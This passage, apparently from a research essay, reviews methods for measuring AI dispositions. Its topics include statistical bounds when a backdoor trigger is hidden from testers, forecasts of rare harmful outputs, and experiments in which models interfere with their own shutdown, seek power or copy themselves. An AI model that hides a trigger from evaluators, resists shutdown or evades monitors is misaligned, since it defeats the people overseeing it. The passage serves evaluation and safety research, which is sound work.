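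Suppose the trigger appears in 20 per cent of uses (δ = 0.2) and 0.01 per cent of tests (ε = 0.0001), the unsafe model always fails when the trigger appears (*L* = 1), and the evaluator runs 1,000 tests (*m* = 1,000). The model's real failure rate is either 0 or 20 per cent. The chance that the evaluator never meets the trigger is about 90 per cent, and her expected error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 4.5 percentage points. The true minimum is about twice as large, because an evaluator who has seen no trigger and answers "10 per cent" is wrong by 10 points whichever model she has, and moving her estimate closer to one model's rate moves it further from the other's.

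The rule of three still holds in this example. After 1,000 passes it puts the failure rate in tests below 0.3 per cent, and the unsafe model's rate in tests is 0.01 per cent. She goes wrong only if she assumes the same limit holds in use. With 30,000 tests she would have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the trigger, but if the trigger never occurs in the test distribution, then by Santos-Grueiro's theorem no number of tests will help.

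An adaptive evaluator writes her own prompts and chooses each one in the light of earlier answers, so she might go looking for the trigger. To prevent this, Srivastava hides it at random. A random function marks each possible input as a trigger with probability ε, so whatever prompt she tries next has only that chance of being one. Her expected error is then at least

(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

With the same numbers, this is about 0.00002, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the passive bound. The random marking applies to both the evaluator's inputs and users' inputs, so on average the trigger is as rare in use as in tests, and the unsafe model does hardly more harm than the safe one. A trigger can be rare in tests and common in use only if something links it to use, as geography does with snow. An evaluator may guess such a link and write it into a prompt. However, Srivastava also shows, under standard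 assumptions from cryptography, that a trigger could in principle be present in every use and still be practically impossible to find by questioning the model.

This is a single-author preprint, and its proofs vary in quality. The passive bound is correct but half as strong as it could be. The adaptive bound needs the assumption that users' inputs are spread over many different prompts, which the theorem leaves out. If every user sent the same prompt, the evaluator could send it once and know the risk exactly, but the theorem implies that she must still make an error. The preprint also gives 2,996 as the number of tests required to find a trigger of probability 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, but the proof shows only that this many are enough, and 2,995 are also enough.

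The later results are weaker. Srivastava proposes estimating risk with a probe, a detector that reads a model's internal state and reports whether the trigger is active, and claims that a correction removes the bias caused by the probe's mistakes. The proof of this claim contains an algebraic error. If the trigger is active in 10 per cent of inputs, the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, and the model always fails on the trigger and never otherwise, the corrected estimate of the failure rate on triggered inputs is 56 per cent instead of 100. The next proof still includes an abandoned calculation. An extension to triggers that only partly change a model's answers contradicts the adaptive bound, because its proof gives an error of zero in exactly the case the main theorem covers.

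Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst cases and do not imply that ordinary training produces models with hidden triggers. In practice, they show evaluators that the quantity to worry about is the gap between δ and ε, which drives the passive bound. An evaluator whose tests come from real conversations may have reason to think this gap is small.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

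A pass shows only that the model behaved well once. The model may have had a one-in-a-million chance of failing that test or a one-in-ten chance, but the pass counts the same under the rule of three. Researchers have tried to recover these probabilities so they can estimate failure rates far below 3/*n*.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a small version of the problem, using models with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards, and eight artificial sources of random text. They wanted to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next word. To measure the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs.

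One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a source altered to make the rare failure common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the altered source produces 100 failures in 1,000 runs, and each failing input is 10,000 times less likely under the original source. Each failure then counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.01 in 1,000, or one in 100,000. The other family fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the network and extrapolates to its extreme end. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. But importance sampling has to find at least some inputs that cause the failure, which may be as hard as finding an attack on the model, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation.

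Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied safety-relevant behaviour in full-sized models, mainly versions of Anthropic's Claude. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, and looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, predicts that the largest values in a big sample will often follow a regular pattern. Here, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts should multiply the logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same fraction.

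For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a failure probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10 per cent. An evaluator who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have recorded 1,000 passes, but the trend in their failure probabilities would still have been a warning. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it.

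In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. Some missed by much more, which raised the average error on a logarithmic scale to the equivalent of a factor of about 50. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250, and underestimated the risk in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for their method.

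For most of this experiment they measured the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because that takes little compute. But a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku they sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that signalled the information. The forecasts were closer there, and in 75 per cent of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

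Jones and colleagues also forecast something closer to corrigibility. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude different jobs and personalities, and asked it two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding being taken offline or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 on questions where no system prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than the alternative. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions might not match what a model does in open-ended situations.

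All these forecasts have two limits. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, so applying the method to billions of uses relies on the pattern holding further than anyone has checked. They also assume that the test prompts and the prompts in use come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when a user adapts his prompts to the model's refusals, and it also fails for the unsafe model in Srivastava's example.

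Estimating the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer takes many samples when that probability is very low. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number needed by applying importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They steered the model's activations to make a less safe version of it, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. This matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

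Their brute-force results also show how little one answer per prompt reveals. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models that had received safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the top-scoring token each time, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

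Small changes in wording also greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19 per cent chance when the request was reworded in one particular way. Rewordings are therefore worth including in a test set, even though they are not fully independent tests.

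Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30 per cent of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were accurate. Since they split the rewordings at random, most of the "unseen" prompts were probably new wordings of requests already tested, which is easier than predicting new requests. Their method also requires access to the weights, and they studied fairly small models in single exchanges. They used a model to judge harm, and they note that a capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge fails to recognise.

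The most direct successor to Wu and Hilton's work is *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, in which Parulekar and Liu (2026) break a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, if a failure has five stages and an input has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each stage from the one before, the failure has a probability of one in 100,000. A researcher can estimate the probability of each stage with a modest number of samples. Parulekar and Liu apply this method to the activations of the same small models that Wu and Hilton used.

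They also object to how earlier work scored estimates. Importance sampling often finds no failures and returns an estimate of zero, which the old scoring formula could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real application. Under a new formula that can handle zeros, the best method depended on how heavily each kind of mistake counted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the chain method did better in two of the three models and nearly tied in the other. When underestimates counted for much more, an older extrapolation method could win because it tends to overestimate. Someone deciding whether to release a model that might help to cause a disaster may prefer the method that tends to overestimate the risk.

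### A limit for each kind of situation

All of these methods give a number for a distribution of situations that someone has to choose, just as someone has to choose the weighting in a claim about normal conditions. A low overall rate can hide failures in one kind of situation, as it did for the agent that ignored only late cancellations. If an agent obeyed all 1,000 cancellations in that test, the upper limit on its overall failure rate would be about 0.3 per cent. The limit for late cancellations would be 26 per cent by the exact formula, because only ten of the tests covered them.

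An evaluator could set a separate limit on the failure rate for each kind of situation. To get the limit below 0.1 per cent for each of 1,000 kinds, at 95 per cent confidence, she needs 3,000 passes in each, or 3 million in total. But as many as 50 of those limits could be wrong on average. For 95 per cent confidence that all of them hold, she needs about 9,900 passes for each kind, or nearly 10 million in total. That may be practical for one-line questions but not for jobs that run overnight.

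The tester also has to list the kinds of situation. A claim that the agent is corrigible covers situations nobody has listed, and for those the number of tests, *n*, is zero. Since (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 for any failure rate *p*, the test record can't rule out even a 100 per cent failure rate there. Any confidence about those situations has to come from background knowledge.

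## Measuring a disposition by varying its conditions

An evaluator who counts passes treats each test as another sample from a pool. She can instead choose tests that differ in a known way, record how the behaviour changes, and use the pattern to predict what the system would do in conditions she has not tried. Voudouris and colleagues argue that only the second approach measures a disposition.

### A function instead of a score

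On their account, measuring a disposition means estimating the whole function p(*v* | π, θ) by varying the situation's features π while holding the system fixed. Agent B, for example, ignored only late cancellations, so its probability of ignoring a cancellation as a function of elapsed time is 0 for the first hour and 1 after that. This response function is the same for the hospital and for the customer with short jobs, although their failure rates differ.

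Voudouris and colleagues break the measurement into four steps:

1. Fix the system. The evaluator states exactly which system she is testing.
2. Hypothesise the causes. She proposes which features of the situation change the behaviour, such as elapsed time or the cost of stopping.
3. Measure those features independently. She puts each test on a scale before the system takes it, so that "high pressure" cannot come to mean "whatever made the model misbehave".
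4. Vary the features and map the result. She runs each setting many times and estimates how the probability changes.

The first hypotheses are expected to be wrong. The builders of early thermometers had mistaken theories of heat, but they could correct their assumptions because they had stated them.

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their objection to benchmark averages with a cup of tea. Someone with no theory of heat dips in several tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and notes whether each liquid passes its mark, whether the chocolate melts and whether each person flinches. Five of the eight indicators respond, so he reports a temperature of 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would usually score higher, but a different set of indicators would give a different number, and he can't use the score to predict anything outside the range he has tried. Voudouris and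 colleagues think a score of 62.5 per cent on a mathematics benchmark has the same faults. This seems right when someone uses the score to describe mathematical ability in general. An average is still useful if the questions match the mix that matters, as when a developer replays a sample of real conversations.

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, improves on the average by separating a system's ability from a question's difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that system *j* answers question *i* correctly is

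exp(θⱼ − *b*ᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − *b*ᵢ)),

where θⱼ is the ability and *b*ᵢ the difficulty. If the two are equal, the system has an even chance, and if its ability is higher by 1, its chance is about 73 per cent. Researchers usually estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from one table of right and wrong answers. Voudouris and colleagues object that "difficult" then means only that many systems got the question wrong. Nobody learns whether long numbers or long chains of reasoning caused the errors, so nobody can write a new question of a chosen difficulty.

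They also object, less convincingly, that adding other systems to the comparison changes a system's measured ability. If the Rasch model fits the data, adding stronger systems shifts every ability by the same amount and leaves the differences between systems unchanged. The objection has more force when the model fits badly, for instance because some systems struggle with long numbers and others with long chains of steps. In any case, they are criticizing data-driven uses of the method. Psychologists who study working memory use similar models, but they have a theory that predicts which lists people will find harder to recall.

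### The honesty illustration

Voudouris and colleagues sketch how the four steps would apply to honesty under social or instrumental pressure. They would vary three features of a conversation: how much moral justification the user gives for the request, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. They would then record how often the model gives "disallowed procedural advice" at each setting. They call this a toy illustration and tested no models. They also say that all three features still need a concrete theory before anyone can define them adequately.

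The behaviour they chose is an odd measure of honesty, because a model can explain how to pick a lock against its instructions without saying anything false, and it can refuse by lying that it doesn't know how. Their function would describe how readily a model gives in to a request. To measure honesty, an evaluator could pick facts the model demonstrably knows, such as a defect in a product it is selling, and record whether its answers contradict them.

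With four levels of each feature there are 64 combinations, and 100 runs of each makes a manageable 6,400 runs, enough to estimate each probability to within about 10 percentage points. It is much harder to say what makes one message more urgent than another without looking at how the model responds to them.

Voudouris and colleagues add that honesty may not follow the S-shaped curve that suits capabilities, because a system can be too honest for some tasks as well as not honest enough.

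### One number on a scale

A tendency that can be too strong or too weak needs a different formula, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* supplies one. (José Hernández-Orallo worked on both papers.) Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, at $15. An overcautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Each question therefore has an ideal band, running from *b*ₗ to *b*ᵤ on a scale from −3 to +3. The probability that a system with tendency θ answers correctly is proportional to

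σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) × σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and *a* sets how sharply the probability drops at the edges. The first factor is small when θ lies below the band and the second when θ lies above it. Further adjustments bring the probability to 1 in the middle of the band and to about one half at each end.

The researchers represented a model's disposition on each trait as a single number, θ. They studied four traits: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They wrote about 250 easy three-option questions for each trait, and GPT-4.1 used a written rubric to mark the ideal band for every question. They gave twelve models system prompts that pushed them to each of the seven levels from −3 to +3, and estimated θ from which questions each model got right.

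In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait, the measured level correlated at 0.9 or higher with the level requested in the prompt. Introversion was the exception, with only 4 of the 12 models reaching 0.9. The high correlations show that the scale can detect a tendency written into a prompt. They are weaker evidence that it can detect an unprompted one, such as the strong taste for risk that its score (−2.79) indicated for Llama 3.2 with no prompt.

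The researchers also tested whether the ratings help predict performance. They trained a classifier to forecast which questions a model would get right, first using ratings of each question's demands on 18 capabilities, then adding ratings of its propensity demands. They used six existing benchmarks, none of which was designed around a propensity. In the harder test, where the classifier predicted results on a benchmark left out of its training, the added ratings raised its AUROC by a small amount, 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. When it predicted new questions from benchmarks it had already seen, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

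The scale is still rough. The follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extends the method to 28 traits and 8,376 questions. One language model wrote each question to fit a particular band, and a second model rated the band without seeing the first one's label. The two agreed exactly on 30.5 per cent of the questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2 per cent. One level is a large error on a seven-level scale. The battery covers agreeableness, altruism and benevolence, which overlap with kindness, but not corrigibility, and the researchers have not yet used it to estimate any system's propensity.

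### Advice in everyday dilemmas

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) started from psychological questionnaires that ask people how far they agree with statements like "I am quick to express an opinion". A model's answers show only what it claims about itself, so the Google team turned 161 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into situational judgment tests. Each test is a short dilemma with one action that expresses the trait and one that goes against it. In one, a user's sister has missed the deadline for repaying $500 and has just lost her job, and the user asks whether to demand the money now.

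After human checks, 2,357 dilemmas remained. Ten people from a pool of 550 chose an action for each, and 25 models answered each dilemma 20 times in free text. Another model sorted the answers by which of the two actions they recommended. For each dilemma, Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the share of people who chose the trait-expressing action with the share of each tested model's answers that recommended it.

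When at least eight of the ten people agreed, the large models usually sided with them, though some of the best went the other way in 15 to 20 per cent of cases when agreement was below nine in ten. One dilemma concerned a flash sale on a trip to Iceland that would end in five minutes, before the user could check his savings or work schedule. All ten people advised waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking. When people were evenly split, each model usually gave the same recommendation in over 90 per cent of its answers, though different models favoured different options.

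Taubenfeld and colleagues call this overconfidence, but they compare the spread among ten people with the spread among 20 answers from one model. One person asked the same question 20 times would probably be consistent too. The comparison matters if the model is meant to stand in for a population, as in a simulated survey, but less for judging what a single adviser is disposed to say.

The team also asked the models to rate their agreement with the original statements, reworded to describe how they give advice. Every model's score was in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale. But in dilemmas where people disagreed, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. An evaluator should therefore not treat a model's description of its own character as a measurement of that character.

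This study measures a disposition as the average rate at which a model recommends one kind of action. It generated 16 dilemmas from each statement, but these differ in many ways, so nobody can tell which feature of a dilemma made a model more cautious or more hasty. By the standard of the four steps, the study is a carefully made benchmark but not yet a response function. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026), summarising the work on Google Research's website under the same title, write that their goal is to compare dispositions with human behaviour, not to quantify them.

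### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues came closest to carrying out the four steps. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, they built 11 scenarios in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant filters a chief executive's workplace messages and could suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. They varied 12 factors in every scenario, with a few exceptions, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models.

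Six factors were "strategic", meaning that they ought to matter to a system that pursues goals by whatever means work. They included whether someone was threatening to replace the model, whether its goals conflicted with those of the people around it, whether humans would review its actions, and whether the forbidden action would succeed. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and explicit instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour. For each sample, the researchers set every factor at random, independently of the others, and then fitted a formula in which each factor multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by some amount:

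P(misbehaviour) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁ − … − *c*₁₂)).

Here *b* is a baseline for the model and scenario, and each *c* depends on the setting of one factor. On the odds scale, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent is about the same size as a rise from 33 to 50 per cent, since both roughly double the odds.

Järviniemi and colleagues treat a disposition, such as self-preservation, as an underlying tendency that appears in how behaviour *changes* when a factor changes, and they give much less weight to the overall rate. Suppose one model interferes with its own shutdown less often than others do. It might care less about surviving, or it might be reluctant to meddle with procedures people have set up. Both explanations fit the observed rate, but they predict different behaviour when a threat to the model looks nothing like a shutdown procedure. The researchers would compare how often the model interferes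 when doing so could save it and when it couldn't. A difference would be evidence of self-preservation.

Järviniemi and colleagues' first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they modified the scenarios until some appeared. This common practice can create a false result. Suppose a researcher keeps adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had nothing to do with it, because the researcher stopped at a version that happened to score high, and almost any change will bring the rate back towards normal. The team reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on random combinations of factors and on randomly chosen models. Because they adjusted the scenarios to produce misbehaviour, their rates do not estimate how often these models would misbehave in ordinary use.

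The researchers found that strategic and non-strategic factors predicted misbehaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, a conflict between its goals and people's, telling it not to do things that humans would disapprove of, and instructions about acting independently. The effect of oversight, one of the features in the honesty sketch, was not among the largest. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, though individual models varied widely. The researchers are less sure of the trends than of their findings about single models.

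The rough tie between the two groups depends on which factors the researchers put in them. They say their division was a judgement call, and a list with more kinds of instruction and fewer irrelevant details would probably have made the non-strategic group look stronger. The individual effects are more useful, because they show which changes to these scenarios make misbehaviour more likely.

### Pressure, and what happens after it stops

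All three studies measure behaviour in one situation at a time. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Marzieh Zare proposes testing whether a trait survives sustained pressure by comparing how a model and a control recover afterwards. She borrows the idea from Aristotle's account of virtue. In her terms, appropriate responses form a region that moves with the context, and a system with good character keeps returning to it.

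The pressure has to last, because almost any system drifts back after a single nudge. If a control that only imitates the trait recovers equally well, the test has failed to tell the trained trait from the imitation. Recovery also doesn't show whether the trait is good, since a cruel system may return to its cruelty just as reliably, so that has to be judged separately.

Testing whether a frozen model recovers from pressure takes more care than testing a person. If the evaluator starts a new conversation after the pressure stops, a model without stored notes will recover fully whatever its character, because nothing carries over. If she continues the same conversation, the earlier abuse is still in the input, so the pressure has not fully gone and the test measures how much old text influences new answers. Suppose a user spends 20 messages mocking a model for being kind and then asks for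 help with a cover letter. A curt reply might show that the kindness was shallow, or that the model took the mockery as a sign of the tone this user prefers.

Zare acknowledges part of this, saying that talk of a system settling back into a state is largely figurative for current language models and becomes literal only for systems with lasting memory and something at stake for themselves. She proposes following such an agent over a long period to see whether its experience changes how it acts even when nobody puts the relevant memory back into its input. She has not run any of these tests. In terms of response functions, her proposal adds interaction history to π, which seems worth doing for any agent that works for days at a time.

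### Extending the curve

A response function could also predict behaviour in situations that nobody can safely or ethically stage, such as a request for a working plan to attack a power grid. Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying features in harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, then extrapolating the function to the dangerous tasks. They say the main scientific challenge is finding features that both kinds of task share.

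Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an agent would ignore a cancellation when stopping would mean losing $10 million of work, but she can stage only small losses. She finds that the odds of ignoring the cancellation are 1 to 1,000 when stopping costs $10, 2 to 1,000 at $100, 4 to 1,000 at $1,000 and 8 to 1,000 at $10,000. The odds double with each tenfold increase in the loss. If this continues, they reach 64 to 1,000 at $10 million, a probability of about 6 per cent. A simple failure count would have shown a rate below 1 per cent and given her no way to estimate the rate at large losses.

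The prediction assumes that the curve keeps its shape. An agent that would do anything to avert a loss above $1 million could match all four measurements and still ignore 90 per cent of cancellations when the loss would be $10 million. This is a practical case of Goodman's problem, since many curves pass through the same four points. Models do sometimes change abruptly, as they did on long sums. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* reports a smaller problem of this kind. When a prompt pushed OpenAI's o1 to the extreme low end of the ultracrepidarianism scale, the fitted value was −13.68 with an uncertainty of 393, on a scale from −3 to +3.

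The evaluator can test whether the curve holds a little beyond the data used to fit it. She could set aside the $10,000 results, fit the curve to the results for the other three amounts, and see whether it predicts the ones she set aside. If it does, she has some reason to trust the curve at $100,000, and less at $10 million.

The evaluator also needs to have listed every feature that matters. Suppose the agent's odds of ignoring a cancellation are 50 times as high when there is no backup of the lost work. Every test runs on a practice system with a backup, and the $10 million job has none. The odds there are 3,200 to 1,000, so the agent ignores the cancellation about 76 per cent of the time, instead of the 6 per cent her function predicts. Her function is accurate for every situation she tested. Running ten times as many tests would make her more certain of the 6 per cent but would not move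 it closer to 76, because every test had a backup and the data fit a multiplier of 50 as well as a multiplier of 1.

An evaluator could discover that backups affect an agent's behavior if she thought to remove them from half the tests. But twenty features with two settings each have about a million combinations. A formula like the one Järviniemi and colleagues used needs only 21 numbers to cover them, but it assumes that the features' effects on the odds multiply. An agent might react only when the loss is large, there is no backup and no one is observing. An evaluator who changed one feature at a time from a safe starting point would miss this. Drawing the settings at random, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, at least produces some tests in which all three conditions occur together.

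An evaluator may be unable to vary the real stakes, because a $10 million loss in a staged test is only a description of a loss. If the model can tell the test is staged, her measurements show only how it behaves in simulations.

### How engineers know the strength of steel

Voudouris and colleagues compare their method to how engineers estimate a material's tensile strength without pushing it to failure. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the standard tensile test pulls a sample until it breaks. Engineers can apply the result to a bridge without breaking the bridge because two pieces of the same steel behave very much alike.

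Ordinary structural steel stretches in proportion to the load until it is about 0.12 per cent longer than its original length. Then it yields, stretching much further with hardly any increase in load. Engineers know where this happens because they have pulled many samples past that point. They could not have learned it by extrapolating from small loads, because a straight line drawn through those measurements would overestimate the stress at a stretch of 1 per cent about eightfold.

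Even so, engineers' list of relevant features was once incomplete. During the Second World War, some welded American cargo ships and tankers broke in two. Investigators traced much of the trouble to steel that had passed its tests in warm conditions but was brittle in the cold. Engineers now test steel for toughness at the lowest temperature they expect in service.

An evaluator has one advantage over the engineer because she can copy a model exactly and test the copy as hard as she likes in a closed environment. This helps her find where a curve bends if she can reproduce the conditions that bend it. But she has no equivalent of the broken ships from which to learn what those conditions are.

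## Whether weights, proofs or deliberate training can supply ground truth

Even without a record of past failures, a developer evaluating a model has a complete description of it, which no engineer ever had for a steel beam. She can inspect every weight and run the model on any input. This access might seem to give her the ground truth about the model's dispositions that tests are supposed to recover. She could try to read a disposition off the weights or prove mathematically that the model has it. She could also train a disposition into the model, so that she would know the right answer before testing began.

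### Settled facts that nobody can list

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. With 100,000 choices for each position, there are 10 to the power of 500,000 possible full-length inputs. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom had checked a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, they would by now have checked all inputs of up to 21 tokens and a small fraction of those with 22.

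The network's arithmetic still determines a definite probability for each possible output on every one of these inputs. Similarly, the 10^500,000th decimal digit of π is either even or odd, although almost certainly nobody will ever find out which. Carnap left "soluble" undetermined in cases that no test or law covered, but a network's arithmetic covers every input. If someone defines a trait as a condition on the outputs, such as stopping with a probability of at least 95 per cent on every input in a stated set, then the model either has that trait or doesn't, even if the set is far too large to check.

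The weights alone do not fully determine a model's behaviour. Computers round the numbers they calculate with, and different software rounds at different points, so the same network can give slightly different outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects a yearly contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove things about neural networks. The organisers run every claimed counterexample in one fixed version of one program. They concede that this makes the results reproducible but gives no verdict independent of the software when a case lies extremely close to a boundary. In a language model at temperature zero, two tokens whose scores differ only in the seventh digit might swap places on another machine, and every later token could then differ too. Strictly, the definite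 disposition belongs to the weights together with the software and hardware that run them.

For an agent, the weights also supply only part of the answer to many questions. *Finkish Dispositions* repeats Martin's point that dispositions can come in pairs. A certain disc is disposed to give Lewis a sensation of yellow, and he is disposed to have that sensation in its presence, so we can ascribe the disposition to the disc, to Lewis, or to both together. An agent and the hospital it works for are a similar pair. The agent's actions over a month depend on what the staff and their computers send back after each step, and nobody can calculate those responses from the weights.

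### Finding a causal basis inside the network

Even where the weights determine the answer, researchers still have to extract it. On Lewis's analysis, the complete set of weights is a causal basis for everything the model is disposed to do, but saying so is about as informative as saying that a glass breaks because of what it is made of. To identify a trait from the model's internals, researchers need a smaller part or pattern that accounts for that trait in particular.

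Lewis noted that different fragile things may have different causal bases for their fragility. The same may hold for models. One model might stop when told because something in its processing tracks who has the authority to give orders, and another because training made it obey any imperative sentence. Both pass a test in which the legitimate overseer says "stop", but a researcher who could recognise the first mechanism would not find it in the second model. A single model might also use one mechanism in coding and another in conversation. Failing to find a known basis is therefore weak evidence that a disposition is missing.

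Lewis also allowed a causal basis to include negative properties, such as the lack of something, whereas Tugby's argument about the robot Batfink relied on the premise that an absence can't be a causal ground. If Lewis is right, a model may misdescribe a product because its processing lacks a step that compares its claims with the facts stored in its weights. Someone who searches such a network for a component that produces lies won't find one, because the missing step is the cause.

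Lewis also had to exclude properties that are linked to breaking in the wrong way, such as "either being unstruck or breaking". A struck glass that keeps this property breaks by definition. Researchers can make a similar mistake if they collect the activations from every answer in which a model lied and define a "lying pattern" as whatever those activations share. The pattern fits the past lies by construction, but it might be unrelated to what caused them.

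Suppose a model sometimes invents sources, and researchers find a direction in its activations that is strongly active in 95 per cent of the answers with an invented source and in 5 per cent of the others. The direction is a good detector, but it may indicate only that the user has asked about an obscure subject, which is when a model is most likely to run out of real sources. To show that the direction is part of the causal basis, the researchers would have to weaken it inside the network and see inventions become rarer while the model still answers obscure questions. If the model stops answering them, the researchers have only removed the situations in which it tends to invent sources.

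The researchers would also have to look for other routes to the same behaviour. If invented sources fell from 9 per cent of answers to 2 per cent, something else would be producing the remaining 2 per cent, and a monitor that tracks only this direction would miss it. They would then need to repeat the experiment on kinds of input not used to find the direction, since a pattern found in conversations about history may have no effect when the model drafts a legal brief. The most convincing result would be to predict from the reading that the model will invent a source in a situation nobody has tried, and then confirm it with a run.

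Knowing the causal basis of a disposition is more useful for steel than for a network, because engineers have a theory that predicts the metal's behaviour under any load from its structure. The only complete theory of a network is its own arithmetic, and applying that to an input is the same as running the test. An internal reading is useful when it provides a shortcut. If researchers could show that a model never invents a source unless its activation along a certain direction exceeds a certain value, they would only have to find out which inputs push it that high. But they would need a proof to show that this holds for every input.

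### Rice's theorem and its scope

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. For example, a network can have one input *x* and two hidden nodes, where the first node computes max(0, *x*), the second computes max(0, −*x*), and the output is the first minus the second. If *x* is positive or zero, the output is *x* − 0, which is *x*. If *x* is negative, the output is 0 − (−*x*), which is also *x*. These two cases prove that the output equals the input for every real number.

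Some people think that a theorem in the theory of computation, which Henry Rice published in 1953, rules out any such proof about the safety of an AI system. The theorem concerns what a program does, as opposed to what its code looks like. If some programs have a property of this kind and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a certain dangerous recipe. This follows from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Suppose we had a procedure that could always tell whether a program prints the recipe. Given any program M, we could write a new program that runs M silently and prints the recipe if M finishes. Checking whether the new program ever prints the recipe would tell us whether M finishes.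 This would work for every M, which contradicts Turing's proof.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI and conclude that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They also argue more directly that if such a verifier existed, someone could build a model that contains the verifier's code, runs it on itself, and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

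But the theorem rules out only methods that have to work for every possible program. Settling the matter for a particular program is sometimes easy. For example, a program that prints the letter A and stops will never print the recipe. The theorem also depends on programs that might run forever, whereas a frozen network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on an input of a given length and always finishes. Melo and colleagues point out that if the input is always *L* bits long, one could run the network on all 2 to the power of *L* inputs and have a "judge" function mark each output acceptable or unacceptable. The question is therefore decidable in principle, but not in practice. The self-contradicting model isn't a problem here either, because a network can't run a verifier that takes more steps than the network itself does.

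Melo and colleagues then claim more generally that if a system always halts, its alignment is decidable. This is true only if its inputs are also limited. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in a version that reads a text and returns a single verdict, as a spam filter might. Such a network always halts. Yet the paper proves that, for some idealised networks that can read texts of any length, no method can always determine whether there is any text the network accepts. The question becomes decidable if the length of the text is limited, or if the network calculates with a fixed number of bits, as networks on real computers do.

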